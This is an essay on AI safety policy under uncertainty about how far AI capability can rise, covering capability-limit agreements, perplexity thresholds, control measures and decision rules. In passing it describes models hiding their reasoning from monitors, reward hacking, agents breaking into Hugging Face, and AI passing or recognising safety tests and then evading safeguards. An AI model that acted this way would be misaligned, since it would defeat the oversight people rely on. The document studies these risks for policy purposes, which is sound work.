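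Suppose a cancer drug takes six years of laboratory research and six years of trials. If AI makes the research ten times faster but the trials still take six years, the total falls from 12 years to 6.6, which is less than twice as fast. AI could still develop hundreds of drugs at once, and after the initial delay they would arrive in large numbers. This explains how Amodei can be very sceptical of fitting 100 years of progress into one year, yet open to fitting 1,000 years into five to ten.

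Javorsky replies that hundreds of drugs would compete for the same patients. The severity of that shortage depends on how well the drugs work. Amodei says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs generally falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. A higher ceiling would therefore ease the shortage, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether the cancer came back.

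A cyberattack involves much less waiting, because computers respond in seconds. AI can already break into undefended test networks cheaply, so AI cyberattacks would be a serious danger even if the ceiling is low. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws and fix them. Anyone who expects AI to make software secure should therefore expect it to be good at attacking software that nobody has fixed yet. Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up with attackers, but not if one country's AI is far ahead of everyone else's.

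Making an engineered pathogen takes physical work, so intelligence alone isn't enough. Amodei mainly worries that AI could guide people who lack an expert's skills through the weeks or months of work involved. This danger doesn't depend on a high ceiling, because an AI would only have to match existing experts. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Amodei doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, partly because few people who want to kill at random would have the patience. The gaps in biological knowledge that Javorsky describes would also make it harder to design a new pathogen, so anyone who cites them to doubt that AI will produce cures should also consider them when judging this danger.

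For the election, suppose ten million people vote and one candidate leads by one percentage point, or 100,000 votes. The other candidate would win if just over 50,000 of the leader's voters switched. If one conversation in 50 with an AI changed a vote, that would take about 2.5 million conversations, which would be cheap to run if voters agreed to talk. With a 20-point lead, it would take 50 million conversations, or five for every voter, so the AI would have to be much more persuasive. In either case, a rival campaign with an equally good AI could cancel the effect. The experiments in which AI changed people's stated opinions don't show how many votes a conversation would change.

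### Fair and unfair differences

Even if benefit and harm share the same intelligence ceiling, harm can be easier to achieve. A new drug has to help patients without injuring them, whereas an attacker may not care who else gets hurt. Benefits also tend to need many people's agreement, while harm may need only one person's decision. Suppose a treatment needs approval from ten bodies, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of giving it. The chance that all ten approve is 11 per cent. If ten groups each independently had a 20 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 89 per cent. A pessimist can therefore expect disasters before cures while assuming the same ceiling for both.

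That reasoning applies better to destruction than to a takeover. Amodei explains in a footnote to his second essay that an actor with little power can cause destruction if attack is much easier than defence, but seizing power means overcoming everyone else. Keeping power would also take factories, energy and supplies. Someone who thinks physical delays would stop AI from building drug factories within a year shouldn't expect it to build a drone army in the same year. Equally, an optimist who promises a century of medical progress in a decade should expect something like a century of weapons research in the same period, unless people choose not to pursue it.

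It is unfair to bring up a limit only when it counts against an unwelcome conclusion. An optimist does this by arguing that the world is too slow and messy for an AI takeover but ignoring that slowness when promising cures. So does a pessimist who says AI lacks the data to understand a tumour but assumes it could plan a flawless coup without practice.

Javorsky's alternative needs the same check. She says specialised medical tools would bring the benefits of AI without the systemic risks of superintelligence. Such tools would probably avoid an AI takeover, but they wouldn't prevent all misuse, because a program that predicts which compounds are safe also predicts which are poisonous.

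If one ceiling applies to everything, some of the dangers will probably arrive before most of the medical benefits. An AI good enough to design a cancer cure could attack computer networks as soon as its developers finished training it, but the cure would still need years of trials. Faster trials would shorten that gap, and so would building better defences before the AI is ready.

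## Proposals to limit AI capability by agreement

Building better defences may take longer than building the AI they have to stop. If no natural ceiling limits AI in the meantime, developers or governments could agree on an artificial one. The agreement would need a measure of capability, a threshold, safeguards that a developer must demonstrate before going further, and someone to check compliance and punish cheating. A developer whose model reached the threshold would stop there until its safeguards met the requirements, and could then continue to the next threshold.

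In May 2023, OpenAI suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. It also suggested that an international body, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, could inspect the most powerful projects.

### OpenAI's proposal

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, returned to the idea on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

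OpenAI's main argument for shared limits applies even to AI with good aims. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes its warning that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". For example, if an aligned AI negotiated treaties better than any diplomat, ministers might follow its advice every time without being able to tell whether it had misunderstood what they wanted. However, an AI that was perfectly aligned with people who wanted to stay in control would presumably help them do so, for example by waiting for their approval. The warning makes most sense if an AI with good aims can count as aligned even when people can't correct it.

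Altman and Brockman give no number for the first limit and no timetable. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) adds that they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026) concludes that the proposal amounts to having no limits.

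Whether Downes is right depends on how strict the test of safeguards is. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks monitoring is getting harder, partly because models are learning to manipulate their written reasoning and to think more without writing it down (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The first threshold could become an indefinite halt if developers had to provide such proof, but it would hardly slow them down if they only had to promise careful monitoring.

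### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely words. If the probabilities vary, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean. For example, a model that gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/32 also has a perplexity of 8, because the two probabilities multiply to 1/64, the square of 1/8. Gundlach and colleagues compared developers by loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.08.

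In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence. Predicting data is equivalent to compressing it. An ideal code needs three bits to record a word with probability 1/8, but only one bit for a word with probability 1/2. A model that predicts better has therefore found more of the patterns in the data.

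overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses that OpenAI released. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next word or word fragment rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent, and would reach about 50 per cent in the range Pachocki describes.

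Large changes in ability can therefore accompany small changes in loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who set the limit at 0.70 would be guessing how dangerous a model at 0.71 would be. Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people, although OpenAI wants limits defined that way.

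A limit on loss would have the clear advantage of accounting for improvements in algorithms, which weaken a fixed limit on computing power.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that a model's loss can't fall below the irreducible error, and that nobody knows how large this error is for OpenAI's test, which uses the company's own source code. If the error were 0.72, no model could reach a limit of 0.70, and the limit would never take effect.

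### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's own index of capability:

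| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz also finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit on loss alone would not have prevented most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

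Kaplan also says that developers can change the measured loss by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. For example, models predict text in pieces, and doubling the length of each piece would raise a perplexity of 8 to 64 (8 × 8) even if the predictions were just as good. The model would then seem much further from the limit. An inspector could correct for this by measuring loss per character. It would be harder to stop a developer from leaving most computer code out of the first stage of training and teaching the model to program later.

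Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). One danger is reward hacking, which Kenton and colleagues found in their experiments on debate.

These objections are persuasive against a limit that uses only loss. But Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements, so the disagreement is partly about how much weight to give loss. Kaplan would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and he suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. A common limit on loss would need a common test, because each company now uses its own code. An outside body could write the test and keep it secret so no developer could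 train on it.

### Limits on speed

An agreement could also limit how fast AI improves instead of how capable it becomes. Ord lists several possible restrictions on AI that improves itself, including limits on how much its capability can grow per month and compulsory pauses at set levels. These go further than Ord's proposal that developers report their cycle times, which wouldn't slow anyone down.

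Suppose governments allowed software to become 10 per cent more efficient each month. If the ceiling were only twice the starting level, software would reach it in about seven months, so the speed limit would cause only a short delay. A millionfold improvement would take about 12 years, compared with less than seven months in the example based on Forethought's median values, where the ceiling is 16 orders of magnitude away. A speed limit therefore gives people the most extra time when the ceiling is far away, without giving up the eventual benefits.

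However, the limit would have to specify the scale on which capability is measured. For a chess program rated 2000, a 10 per cent rise in Elo is 200 points, which more than triples its odds of beating a fixed opponent. A 10 per cent rise in those odds is about 17 points. Regulators also couldn't wait for proof that an intelligence explosion had begun, because Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens outside that range.

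Anthropic adopted one kind of speed limit the day OpenAI published its proposal. Landymore (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

A two-week wait would add only about 15 per cent to a three-month cycle but would triple a one-week cycle, so it would matter little at today's pace and much more if AI began to improve itself quickly. It would allow at most 26 model generations a year, but it wouldn't cover an AI that improved its own tools without a new model.

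Pauses at set capability levels would give people time to study each model before anyone built a better one. If the ceiling on intelligence is low, there might be only one or two pauses before progress stopped anyway. A high ceiling could mean many pauses, and developers would lose more by waiting while a rival continued.

### Limits on control and knowledge

Luuk argues that governments should restrict what AI can do and what it knows instead of how intelligent it is. If a takeoff is fast, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence faster than it improves itself, so people must contain it beforehand. If the takeoff is slow enough for people to limit the AI's intelligence, they also have time to restrict its access and knowledge. Luuk adds that a less intelligent AI would be less useful, and that another developer could build the more intelligent one anyway.

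The first part of this argument is weak against agreements like OpenAI's, because those would stop developers from training the next model rather than try to weaken one already running. The second part shows that other restrictions would also have time to work, but not that they would work better. Luuk accepts that lowering intelligence substantially delays progress in every simulated scenario. The best reason to restrict what AI systems control is that even an unintelligent one can do great harm if it runs a power grid.

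Luuk's simulations also suggest that requiring authorisation reduces the advantage of intelligence. In a digital setting without this requirement, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps needed authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. Suppose an ordinary agent needs 90 days for a task and a highly intelligent one needs 10. If both must also wait 30 days for permission, they take 120 and 40 days, so the intelligent agent is three times as fast instead of nine. The intelligent agent still finishes first, and the delay helps only if whoever gives permission can tell when to refuse it.

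Luuk recommends dividing sensitive tasks between people so that persuading one of them is not enough, and keeping dangerous knowledge in separate places. Critical digital actions could also require a physical step, such as turning a key. If the intelligence ceiling is low, these measures address the most likely dangers, including faulty systems and careless delegation. If it is high, they work only if the AI can't find and exploit a flaw in them in time. Luuk accepts that if a superintelligence could always find such a flaw, control would be futile and alignment would be the only protection left, but argues that superintelligence alone doesn't imply this ability. Luuk also expects companies to face commercial pressure to remove barriers that slow their AI down.

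### Limits above and below the natural ceiling

A limit on capability has no effect on what AI can do if it is set above the natural ceiling. If AI could never do better than twice human ability, for example, a limit at ten times human ability would change nothing. Such a limit would cost almost nothing apart from inspections, but it might make people feel safer than they are. It also wouldn't restrict the number of copies, so the dangers Karnofsky describes would remain.

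A limit below the natural ceiling can prevent danger, but it also rules out the benefits of the extra capability, and anyone who breaks it can gain an advantage. Suppose everyone agrees to stop at twice human ability. If the natural ceiling is three times human ability, a defector can build AI at most 1.5 times as capable as that of developers who comply. If the ceiling is a million times human ability, the defector's AI can be up to 500,000 times as capable. A higher ceiling therefore makes a limit more valuable but harder to enforce.

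Enforcement has to deter cheating. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats, and a cheat who is caught gains nothing and incurs a penalty P, cheating is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 4P. But a developer that expected success to bring a decisive advantage over every rival might risk almost any penalty. It might also expect to become too powerful to punish. Inspectors would then have to catch violations before training finished.

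OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost". Together with Anthropic's delay, this shows that developers sometimes slow down without an agreement, but a developer gives up much less by pausing for weeks or months than by accepting a permanent limit. Rivals also tend to catch up, so inspectors would have more developers to watch each year.

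### The Manchester Compact

An agreement could take the form of the "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants to pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the compact on 30 November 2026, and its core principle is that people must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

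Disclosure and independent checks would help fill the enforcement gap in OpenAI's proposal. None of the four topics limits capability, but governments would need similar inspections to enforce a limit. The G20 includes the United States and China, although its agreements aren't legally binding. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law. If negotiations drag on, Britain could have neither for some time.

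## Choosing a safety strategy without knowing the ceiling

Negotiating an agreement could take years, and in the meantime governments have to choose policies without knowing where AI's ceiling is. An insurer doesn't know which drivers will crash, but it has enough records to estimate how many will. Nobody has such records for AI. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call uncertainty deep when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or which model best connects actions to consequences. AI policy is deeply uncertain in both ways, because people disagree about how likely a high ceiling is and whether any existing model of a takeoff is good enough to estimate that probability.

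Even a model that everyone agrees on might not give a useful forecast. Suppose effective compute will grow threefold, tenfold or thirtyfold a year, with equal probability. After five years it will have grown 243-fold, 100,000-fold or about 24 million-fold. The median growth is 100,000-fold and the mean is about 8 million-fold, but a policy designed for either figure could fail badly if growth is much faster or slower. Genewein and colleagues warn that mean and median forecasts of AI progress may therefore be of little help to decision-makers. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) also concludes that sound policy can't depend on one forecast of progress to 2030.

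### Whether risk estimates have a foundation

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore numerical estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), they argue that a forecaster can justify such an estimate to a sceptic in only three ways.

The forecaster can count similar past events, as insurers do. But we can't infer from the usual comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The forecaster can also work from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, but AI has no equivalent theory. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

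These judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, after AI experts and superforecasters had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said 0.12 per cent or less.

Track records may not show whom to trust. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. *AI as Normal Technology* calculates that under a logarithmic score, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95 per cent sure that the better one would come out ahead. The number is this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 forecasts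 each would be enough. But none of those questions would be about human extinction, and someone who is good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting extinction. Data on today's AI don't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that we could learn little about the future systems people worry about from a trend in deaths from current AI.

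In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can check who predicted AI progress accurately. This works for events that happen within a few years, but nobody could check a forecast of extinction that came true.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of guesses that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They think most resilience measures meet this standard.

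The AI Futures Project replies that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if we were safe. Its main example is COVID. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups. One extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, while the other thought this required too many unproven assumptions and that the world rarely changes so fast. The first group was proved right only after the virus had spread.

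The AI Futures Project also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard unevenly. They class nuclear war as a less speculative risk, but forecasters also disagree widely about its likelihood. A quarter of forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that.

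COVID is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't show that governments should restrict AI, because building resilience is also preparation. Rejecting probability estimates doesn't avoid the problem either. A government that allows the open release of very capable models because it considers the danger speculative is acting as if the probability were low.

### A simple comparison

The table compares three strategies. Under "staged limits", developers stop at agreed levels of capability until they have good enough safeguards, as OpenAI has proposed. The numbers are invented and represent the total loss from each strategy, including harm from AI and lost benefits.

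| Strategy (all figures invented for illustration) | Loss with a low ceiling | Loss with a high ceiling | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience only | 5 | 90 | 70 |
| A halt | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| Staged limits | 15 | 35 | 15 |

If p is the probability of a high ceiling, the expected losses are

resilience only = 5 + 85p

a halt = 40 − 20p

staged limits = 15 + 20p.

Staged limits have the lowest expected loss if p is between about 15 and 62 per cent. Resilience alone is best below that range, and a halt is best above it. People who disagree a great deal about the ceiling could therefore support the same strategy.

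Someone who rejects probabilities altogether could use minimax regret. A strategy's regret is how much more it loses than the best strategy for the actual ceiling. If the ceiling is high, for example, resilience alone loses 90 and a halt loses 20, so resilience alone has a regret of 70. Minimax regret means choosing the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is again staged limits.

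But suppose staged limits would lose 80 under a high ceiling, perhaps because a superintelligence could pass every test of its safeguards and then evade them. Staged limits would then never have the lowest expected loss, whatever the value of p. Resilience would be best if p was below a third, and a halt would be best if it was above. The largest regret for staged limits would rise to 60, so minimax regret would favour a halt.

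Two people who both put the chance of a high ceiling at 30 per cent could therefore choose different strategies because they disagree about whether limits and safeguards would work. With the other numbers unchanged, staged limits can have the lowest expected loss only if their loss under a high ceiling is below 70, and they are the best choice by minimax regret only if it is below 55. How well a halt works matters just as much. If secret projects raised the halt's loss under a high ceiling above 35, the original staged limits would be better than a halt wherever the ceiling was.

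### When one scenario dominates

One objection to such calculations is that an extreme scenario can decide the result. Suppose we count extinction as a loss of a million, and relying on resilience alone would lead to extinction if the ceiling is high. Staged limits would then be better than resilience alone even if the chance of a high ceiling were only about one in 100,000.

If staged limits left a 1 per cent chance of extinction under a high ceiling, their expected loss in that case would be about 10,000. A halt that lost 20 would be better than staged limits once the chance of a high ceiling passed 0.25 per cent. But if the halt left a 2 per cent chance of extinction, staged limits would be better again. The choice would depend on small differences between probabilities that nobody can measure.

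Narayanan and Kapoor add that infinite losses lead to absurd conclusions. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, every strategy that leaves any chance of it has the same infinite expected loss, so the calculation can't rank them. Minimax regret doesn't solve this, because it gives far-fetched scenarios as much weight as likely ones. Whichever rule people use, they have to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to include.

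### Testing a plan against many futures

Lempert and others at the research organisation RAND developed robust decision making for problems like this. Analysts start with a plan and run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions. They look for the conditions that make the plan fail, then revise the plan and test it again. They want a robust strategy, which does acceptably well across the plausible futures even if it is best in none.

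Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested a Southern California water agency's long-term plan, which had ignored climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate. These high costs occurred when less rain coincided with less water reaching the ground reserves and larger climate effects on imported water. RAND then added a rule that the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set size. This reduced the number of high-cost futures to about 30 without changing the agency's first steps. Adding more recycling and water storage reduced it to 25. The agency adopted this version, and even some customers who doubted climate change supported it.

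People who disagree about the ceiling on AI might agree on a plan in the same way. Analysts using the method work out what someone would have to believe to choose one option over another. Going by the original table, anyone who prefers a halt to staged limits has to believe either that a high ceiling is more than 62 per cent likely or that some of the table's losses are wrong. Those specific beliefs are more useful to argue about than a general feeling that AI is dangerous. However, RAND could build on existing software for modelling water supplies, and nobody has a comparable model of what a superintelligence would do.

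In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether such methods avoid relying on probabilities. A water plan that succeeds in 175 of 200 futures seems better than one that succeeds in 80, but only if the futures deserve roughly equal weight. They trace the approach partly to the rule of choosing whichever option has the lowest expected loss over the widest range of probabilities. In the original table, this rule selects staged limits, which are best across 47 per cent of the range, compared with 37.5 per cent for a halt and 15 per cent for resilience. But comparing these shares treats every value of p as equally credible, which is itself a judgement about probability.

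### Keeping options open

Mogensen and Thorstad also discuss an older definition of robustness, as the share of acceptable long-term plans that a first decision leaves open. If there were ten acceptable plans for AI, and publishing a very capable model ruled out the six that depend on limiting access, publication would have a robustness of 0.4. The value of being able to choose later, called option value, matters most when a decision is irreversible.

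Suppose a developer could publish a model that would bring a benefit of 10 if the ceiling is low and a loss of 50 if it is high, and the chance of a high ceiling is 15 per cent. Publishing now has an expected value of 1. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 8, but if the developer learned during that year where the ceiling was, it could publish only if the ceiling was low, for an expected value of 6.8. If it learned nothing, publishing a year later would have an expected value of -0.7, and it would have done better to publish at once. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the evidence is likely to improve.

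Delay has irreversible costs too. A government can end a halt, but it can't bring back people who died because a drug arrived later.

### Measures that help under any ceiling

Securing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is one measure worth taking wherever the ceiling lies. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model and can remove its safeguards. If the ceiling is low, good security keeps a powerful tool from criminals, though perhaps only for the few months that open models take to catch up. If the ceiling is high, security also makes other limits more effective, since stopping developers at a threshold achieves less if someone can steal a model that has passed it. Security is expensive and can slow research, but it lets a developer put off the decision to publish the weights, which can't be reversed.

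Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory incident reporting, and so does the AI Futures Project. The existing AI Incident Database relies on news stories, so it misses failures that journalists don't cover. If the ceiling is low, better reporting would expose ordinary faults like those in Epic's sepsis tool. If it is high, reports might show AI systems starting to evade control, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Reporting would help least against an AI that behaved well until nobody could stop it.

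Independent evaluation has a similar weakness, because a very capable AI may recognise a test. Suppose 10 per cent of models are dangerous, and 80 per cent of dangerous models and 95 per cent of safe ones pass an evaluation. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 to about 9 per cent, but a failure raises it to 31 per cent. If the ceiling is high, independent evaluations are worth having as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety. If it is low, they should be more reliable and would catch many ordinary faults that developers miss.

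Defences against biological harm would save lives even if AI never helped anyone make a pathogen, because pandemics also occur naturally. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and early-warning systems, following a series of exercises on advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting dangerous materials works no matter where a terrorist got the instructions. Fixing software flaws helps against both human and AI attackers. These defences might not stop a superintelligence, but they would make attacks harder. Giving all defenders the most capable AI is riskier. Narayanan and Kapoor list making AI widely available for defence among the measures that could make a superintelligence harder to control.

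Governments should also track how much of AI research is automated. Genewein and colleagues call this a relatively modest measure that could have disproportionate benefits. If the ceiling is low, the data may show research speeding up only a little, and governments could relax other restrictions. If the ceiling is high, the data could give early warning of a takeoff. Outsiders can estimate some important figures only indirectly, so companies would have to share private records, with protection for their trade secrets.

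### Measures that depend on the ceiling

Halting AI development is hard to justify if the intelligence ceiling is low, because a halt would give up large benefits to prevent dangers that less drastic measures could reduce. It is easier to justify if the ceiling is high, provided that governments can enforce the halt and researchers use the time to make AI safer.

Racing for a lead requires more to go right. The ceiling must be high enough for the lead to matter, the lead must last long enough to use, and the winner must be able to control its AI. Rivals soon catch up if the ceiling is low. Winning could be disastrous for the winner too if the ceiling is high and nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

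Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keeping as many long-term options as possible, rather than racing or trying to slow AI down. This needn't mean falling behind. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge.

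Relying on human review makes sense under a low ceiling, if an organisation has enough skilled reviewers. Under a high ceiling, reviewers would miss too much for anyone to rely on them alone. An organisation can tell when reviewers start missing too much by hiding known faults in the AI's work and counting how many they catch.

Open release has clear advantages under a low ceiling, since it lets more people study AI, compete with the largest companies and build defences, but under a high ceiling, one release could permanently spread a dangerous ability. Narayanan and Kapoor say wide availability makes society more resilient, but the AI Futures Project doubts that it helps governments respond to a shock. After a terrorist attack, for example, a government would find it easier to tighten sanctions on terrorists with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

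The AI Futures Project doesn't want to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone, because it expects the companies' models to become dangerous long before open ones do. A reasonable compromise would be to allow open models that are well behind the best closed ones, and require outside testing before anyone publishes a more capable one.

### Evidence that should change the strategy

New evidence should change a decision only if it moves a belief past a threshold. Suppose a minister who accepts the original table puts the chance of a high ceiling at 20 per cent. Evidence three times as likely under a high ceiling as under a low one would raise this to 43 per cent, but staged limits would still be best. Weaker evidence, 1.5 times as likely under a low ceiling as under a high one, would lower it to about 14 per cent and make resilience alone the best choice.

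A clear AI lead over the best human forecasters would suggest a high ceiling, and research cycles that got longer despite more AI research would suggest a nearby one. It may be easier to learn whether safeguards work than where the ceiling is. Developers can test how well a weaker monitor finds sabotage by a stronger AI, and measure how quickly the monitor's success rate falls as the capability gap grows. If it falls steeply, staged limits will probably do badly under a high ceiling, so the minister should consider a halt at a lower probability of a high ceiling than before.

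The evidence may not come in time. Genewein and colleagues warn that when some forces speed research up and others slow it down, the difference between them is hard to measure at the start. In the earlier example with Forethought's median values, software improves a thousandfold in less than four months. A government receiving quarterly reports might see only one in that time and could hardly negotiate a treaty before the next.

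The water agency could safely wait five years between checks of its figures. For AI, governments would need monthly figures and would have to agree in advance which results would trigger which responses. For example, if two research cycles in a row each took half as long as the one before, developers might have to pause until outside evaluators had examined the latest model. A false alarm would delay progress by a few weeks. Evidence that the ceiling is low is less urgent, because a government that acts on it late loses some benefits but can still lift its restrictions.
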